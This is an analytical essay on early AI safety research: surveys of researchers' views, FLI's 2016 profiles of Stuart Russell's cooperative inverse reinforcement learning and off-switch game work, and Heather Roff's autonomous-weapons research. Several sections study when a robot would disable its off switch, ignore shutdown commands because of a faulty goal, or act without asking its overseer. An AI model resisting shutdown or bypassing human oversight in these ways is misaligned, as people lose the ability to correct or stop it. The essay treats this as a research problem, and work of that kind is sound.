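No survey measured researchers' support for safety work just before and just after 2015, so nobody can say how much it changed that year. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts, mainly about timing (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median answer gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050. Many experts therefore already thought that human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes.

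The first useful figures on safety come from the spring of 2016, after a year of letters, grants and headlines. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, one of which was the NIPS meeting where LeCun and Ng had spoken. Of these 1,634 people, 352 replied. Asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 48% wanted more than at present, 12% wanted less and most of the rest wanted no change.

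The same survey included a summary of Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. About 70% of those who answered thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. The majority view is close to Ng's position, so most respondents were "stragglers" on the question of what to work on.

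Support for safety research later grew. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that 70% wanted safety research to have more priority, up from 68% in the summer of 2022 and, by their count, 49% in 2016. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016, but the resulting sampling error, about eight percentage points either way, is too small to explain the rise. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Each survey questioned researchers who were publishing at the time, so some of the increase may reflect new people entering the field rather than researchers changing their minds.

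These surveys use the term "AI safety research" broadly. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists long-term existential risks among its examples, but also formal verification and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. A respondent could therefore want more of it without fearing AGI. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

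The people who ran the surveys had ties to FLI. Katja Grace's AI Impacts was a grantee, and in July 2015 Grace described the people behind the project as "big fans" of FLI. Owain Evans, a co-author of the 2016 paper, was another grantee, and the paper thanks FLI for its support. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2023 survey. These ties might raise the suspicion that the surveys exaggerate support for safety research, but the invitations did not reveal the subject, and in 2016 Grace and colleagues found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents on most of the traits they checked. The 2016 results also fit FLI's account of 2015 rather poorly.

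### The distance to AGI in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how far away AGI is, partly because they struggle to define it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave even odds by 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same thing. LeCun's complaint about the term therefore still has merit, but it is harder to argue that the subject is too remote to discuss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Those dates are close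 to the ones Müller and Bostrom collected more than a decade earlier, but they are now only about two decades away. The panel answered in April and May, before the year's later models came out.

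## Conn's profiles of two grantees: Stuart Russell and Heather Roff

By late 2016, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was publishing a series of articles, by several writers, that explained its grantees' projects to a general audience. FLI's *November, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) credits Tucker Davey with articles on Peter Asaro and Benjamin Rubinstein and Sarah Marquart with one on Manuela Veloso, and ends by asking for volunteers to write more. At least two of the articles carry Conn's byline. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), about Heather Roff, came out on 30 November, and the article about Stuart Russell and King Midas on 12 December.

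Both articles end with a notice that they belong to a series on the AI safety grants, which were funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy. The notice omits that FLI ran the competition, though readers might infer it from the word "series". *The AI Wars* had no such notice about FLI's part in the symposium. A later article in the series, FLI's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, also tells researchers where to apply for the 2018 grants, so the series served partly as advertising.

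FLI copied both of Conn's articles onto its reference pages for the two grantees, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) and *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016). Those pages list only Revathi Kumar as author, so anyone who found the articles there would credit the wrong person.

### Russell's robot and the morning coffee

Conn began with a household robot whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the cat, because nobody told it that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell proposed letting robots learn what people want instead of writing down objectives for them.

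*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the formal version, CIRL, as a game between a person and a robot. A quantity θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. In each round, both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to find out what θ is.

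In Conn's example, a robot watches someone's morning routine, works out that coffee matters to them, and starts making it without being asked. Conn added that the robot should not want coffee for itself. Such a desire is the first of two flaws that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified in the simple idea of having a robot watch people and adopt their goals.

Conn left out the second flaw, which is the reason for the word "cooperative". Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher because they don't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who knows the robot is learning should slow down and explain, and the robot should ask questions.

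Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with a person and a robot making paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expects them to make whatever they value most learns only that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1. If all values were equally likely at the start, its best guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

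Conn's summary, that the robot "should learn what people want by watching their actions", therefore fits the older method better than the new one. Russell's words in the article are closer to the paper, since he spoke of robots "interacting with and watching humans" and his imaginary robot asks Midas whether he is sure.

Watching a person for longer also won't always reveal what they want. In a house with nothing but coffee, a person who loves coffee and a person who would take any hot drink both make coffee every morning. The robot can't tell them apart, which matters when the coffee runs out. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) contains a related proof that if every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, seeing one of those actions cannot make the robot certain of the first goal.

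### The off switch

Conn then turned to a newer paper by the same four researchers, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). At the Montreal symposium, LeCun had seen no reason to build self-preservation into a machine. The paper took up that argument, citing an article about Facebook's AI expert, evidently LeCun. It answered with the argument in FLI's research agenda, which Russell had since summed up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

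In their game, the robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once without asking the person, announce the plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
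- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, if the person knows whether the plan is good and stops it only when it is bad.

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so a robot whose only goal is to help has a reason to leave the switch alone. The gain comes entirely from the chance that the robot is wrong. If that chance is 1% instead of 20%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, a gain of only 0.2.

Conn wrote that the researchers had shown that "a robot with a fixed objective" will disable its off switch. Their result is weaker. They proved that a robot that is certain what its plan is worth can still wait if the person is perfectly rational. The robot loses nothing by waiting, because such a person always allows a good plan. It has a reason to disable the switch only if the person might make a mistake. If the plan is certainly worth +10 but the person wrongly stops it 5% of the time, waiting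 is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10.

Since nobody is perfectly rational, Conn's statement is a fair guide to how a very confident robot would treat real people. Omitting the assumption of rationality is a bigger problem in the reassuring half of the article, where uncertainty about the objective gives the robot a "positive incentive" to keep its switch. The robot has that incentive only while the person's judgment is good enough. In the first example, the robot does better to act at once if the person makes the wrong choice more than a third of the time. For the robot that is 99% sure of its plan, the limit is about 2%.

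Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the robot's next best option. π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, so π′ measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the plan's value. C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. More uncertainty (a larger σ²) strengthens the case for waiting, as long as the person is more likely, on average, to allow better plans.

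Later work supports this more qualified version. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of the goal and knows the person to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its switch when the person is imperfectly rational, which doesn't mean that uncertainty is enough. Designers also can't add unlimited uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates is safe to switch off but not very useful, a drawback that Conn did not mention.

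### What if the robot is wrong about what it doesn't know?

The off-switch result also assumes that the person's true preferences are among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, showed what can happen when they are not. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

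The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it thinks the risky action is better than the safe one for both values of θ, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of all games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. That lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the other games. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey.

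Carey preferred a robot that is hard-wired to shut down on command, with that small piece of software carefully verified. In his example, the person then gains 0.9 on average. But even the hard-wired robot fails if it can bypass the point where the person gives the order. Carey's example is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because people want an off switch mainly for when the designers have made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of errors in the robot's model for future work.

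Russell himself helped to find another gap. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, but not whether the assistant's code is written for the old version or the new one. The assistant knows only about the code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

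| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old version, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and to agree on the new one, where it would gain 2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code, so the best assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

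The person benefits from this, so it is hardly a rebellion. But an assistant with a faulty goal might also act without asking, and the person would see the same behaviour. Garber and colleagues found that the obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the assistant less, sometimes make the assistant defer less often. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, but if it can send only limited messages, it may defer less than if it could send none.

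### The grant behind the Midas article

FLI recommended $342,727 for Russell's project, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". The technical abstract on Kumar's page proposes a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning. That describes CIRL well, so on this point the research closely followed the proposal.

The project summary also raises two problems that Conn omitted. The first, which Owain Evans's grant also addressed, is that humans have failings, so an AI system should not conclude from the lack of a cure for cancer that nobody cares about finding one. This example would have fitted easily into an article about watching people. The second is that the system has limited time and must decide when to stop thinking and act. This is the "metareasoning" in the project's title, so Conn covered only half of what the title describes.

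In exchange, Conn gave readers the examples of the cat, the coffee and Midas, which explain value alignment far better than the summary does. She also reported a grant of more than $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. But she credited the off-switch result to "Russell and his team" without naming Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of both papers. She also didn't mention that FLI was only one of several funders of the off-switch paper.

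Another paper from Russell's grant shows why Open Philanthropy worried about what counted as safety research. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the Future of Life Institute described work by Aijun Bai and Russell as an optimisation that gives artificial agents "further foresight" when they plan. The work may be relevant to the project's questions about limited computing time, but it also sounds like a way to make AI more capable, which was not the purpose of the grants.

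### Roff and the word "select"

Conn's article about Roff starts with the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". Roff objected that nobody knows what "select" means, asking, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" A missile that flies to an area and homes in on the first matching signal is autonomous if finding a target counts as selecting it, but it may be merely automatic if selecting means choosing among possible targets.

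At least one specialist, Wyatt, cites Conn's article for Roff's objection, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, published by the US Air Force's Air University. Wyatt says Roff also criticised the word "engage", which Conn did not report. Wyatt also lists Conn among scholars with competing definitions of autonomous weapons, although Conn was FLI's communications director and the article proposes no definition of its own.

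Roff also used public sources to compile a database of 284 weapons systems. States had been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the same two or three systems kept coming up, such as Israel's Harpy. Roff built the database after the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more information. It covers major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries, which Roff listed as Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany.

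Roff recorded about 20 variables for each system and combined them into three indices:

- **Self-mobility** is how well the system can move by itself.
- **Self-direction** is how well it can find and identify a target once it has its orders.
- **Self-determination** is how far it can plan, communicate, and set or change its own goals.

Conn reported that most "smart" weapons score highly on the first two, and that few, if any, have capabilities of the third kind. Scoring weapons this way is more useful than sorting them into autonomous and non-autonomous, since it shows which functions armies have already automated. But the choice of countries limits the data. By the rule Roff described, the database would exclude even the Harpy, because Israel is not among the five countries.

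Conn also interviewed Roff and Asaro together for the Future of Life Institute podcast *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), released the same day as the article. Roff put the number of systems at "about 250" in the podcast and said a few were still in development. Conn wrote that Roff marked each weapon as having or lacking each capability, but the variables Roff listed in the podcast include the date of first deployment, which can't be recorded as a yes or no. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding.

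### Meaningful human control

Armed forces often promise to keep a human "in the loop", a phrase FLI's research agenda had also used. Conn quoted Roff as saying that the phrase may be "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems". In the podcast, Roff immediately corrected herself, saying she meant what might be risky or have unintended consequences, not necessarily what was wrong with the systems. Conn cut the correction, which made Roff sound more hostile to the technology.

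The article also leaves out Roff's alternative to the "loop", a term that might mean the few seconds around pulling a trigger or the whole process by which commanders set goals and approve targets. Roff preferred to ask what task people are giving the machine, how broad that task is, and how much they know and control before they release the machine. The longer it then operates, the more the situation can change, and the harder it becomes to hold anyone responsible.

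Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", wrote a paper for the UN talks on what the phrase should require. Conn listed some of the elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user; the chance to intervene in time; and human control during attacks. Her summary is accurate enough, but it is hard to picture from it what would fall short of meaningful human control.

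Roff gave such a case in the podcast. Under the laws of war, a commander must take precautions in each attack and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. If she releases a weapon that can move from one attack to the next without checking back with her, she has in effect handed that judgment to the machine. Roff considered this illegal and immoral. She acknowledged that an "attack" could be more than a single shot but left states to decide how much more, so the standard still depends on a disputed definition.

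Roff also treated control during attacks as part of a scheme of three circles. The first covers preparation before a war, such as training and legal reviews of weapons. The second covers the conduct of the war, and the third covers holding people to account afterwards.

Asaro concentrated on accountability. War crimes usually require intent, so there may be nobody to convict if a machine does something nobody intended. Victims of a missile, unlike victims of a self-driving car, cannot sue the manufacturer, so missile makers have less reason to fix what went wrong. Asaro feared that commanders might one day excuse an atrocity by saying "the robots just did that that day". Conn could reasonably leave liability out of the article, because Davey had covered it in the series nine days earlier.

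Asaro also thought that the UN talks were moving away from defining autonomous weapons and towards requiring human control over each decision to attack. States could then regulate the weapons without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. Wyatt was less hopeful, because states had not agreed on what meaningful human control means either. He added that human control does little good if operators trust the machine too much, and cited the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a warning about semi-autonomous systems. The off-switch game has the same difficulty, since it too depends on a person who knows enough to overrule the machine.

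The UN talks moved from informal meetings to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. States later asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the agreement would be a treaty.

Conn's profile of Roff follows the grant more closely than the profile of Russell does. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, the Future of Life Institute's record of Roff's $136,918 award, promises a conceptual framework and a dataset, and Conn described both. But the dataset was supposed to be free to download, and Conn did not say where to find it or whether it was available yet.

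The article also obscures the role of Article 36. According to the grant's technical abstract, the group would carry the project's results "directly into the international diplomatic community". Conn introduced it only as the source of a phrase and Roff's partner on a paper. Wyatt lists Article 36 as a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in 2015 FLI had published a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The article described an effort to clarify a definition without mentioning that the organisations behind it already supported bans.
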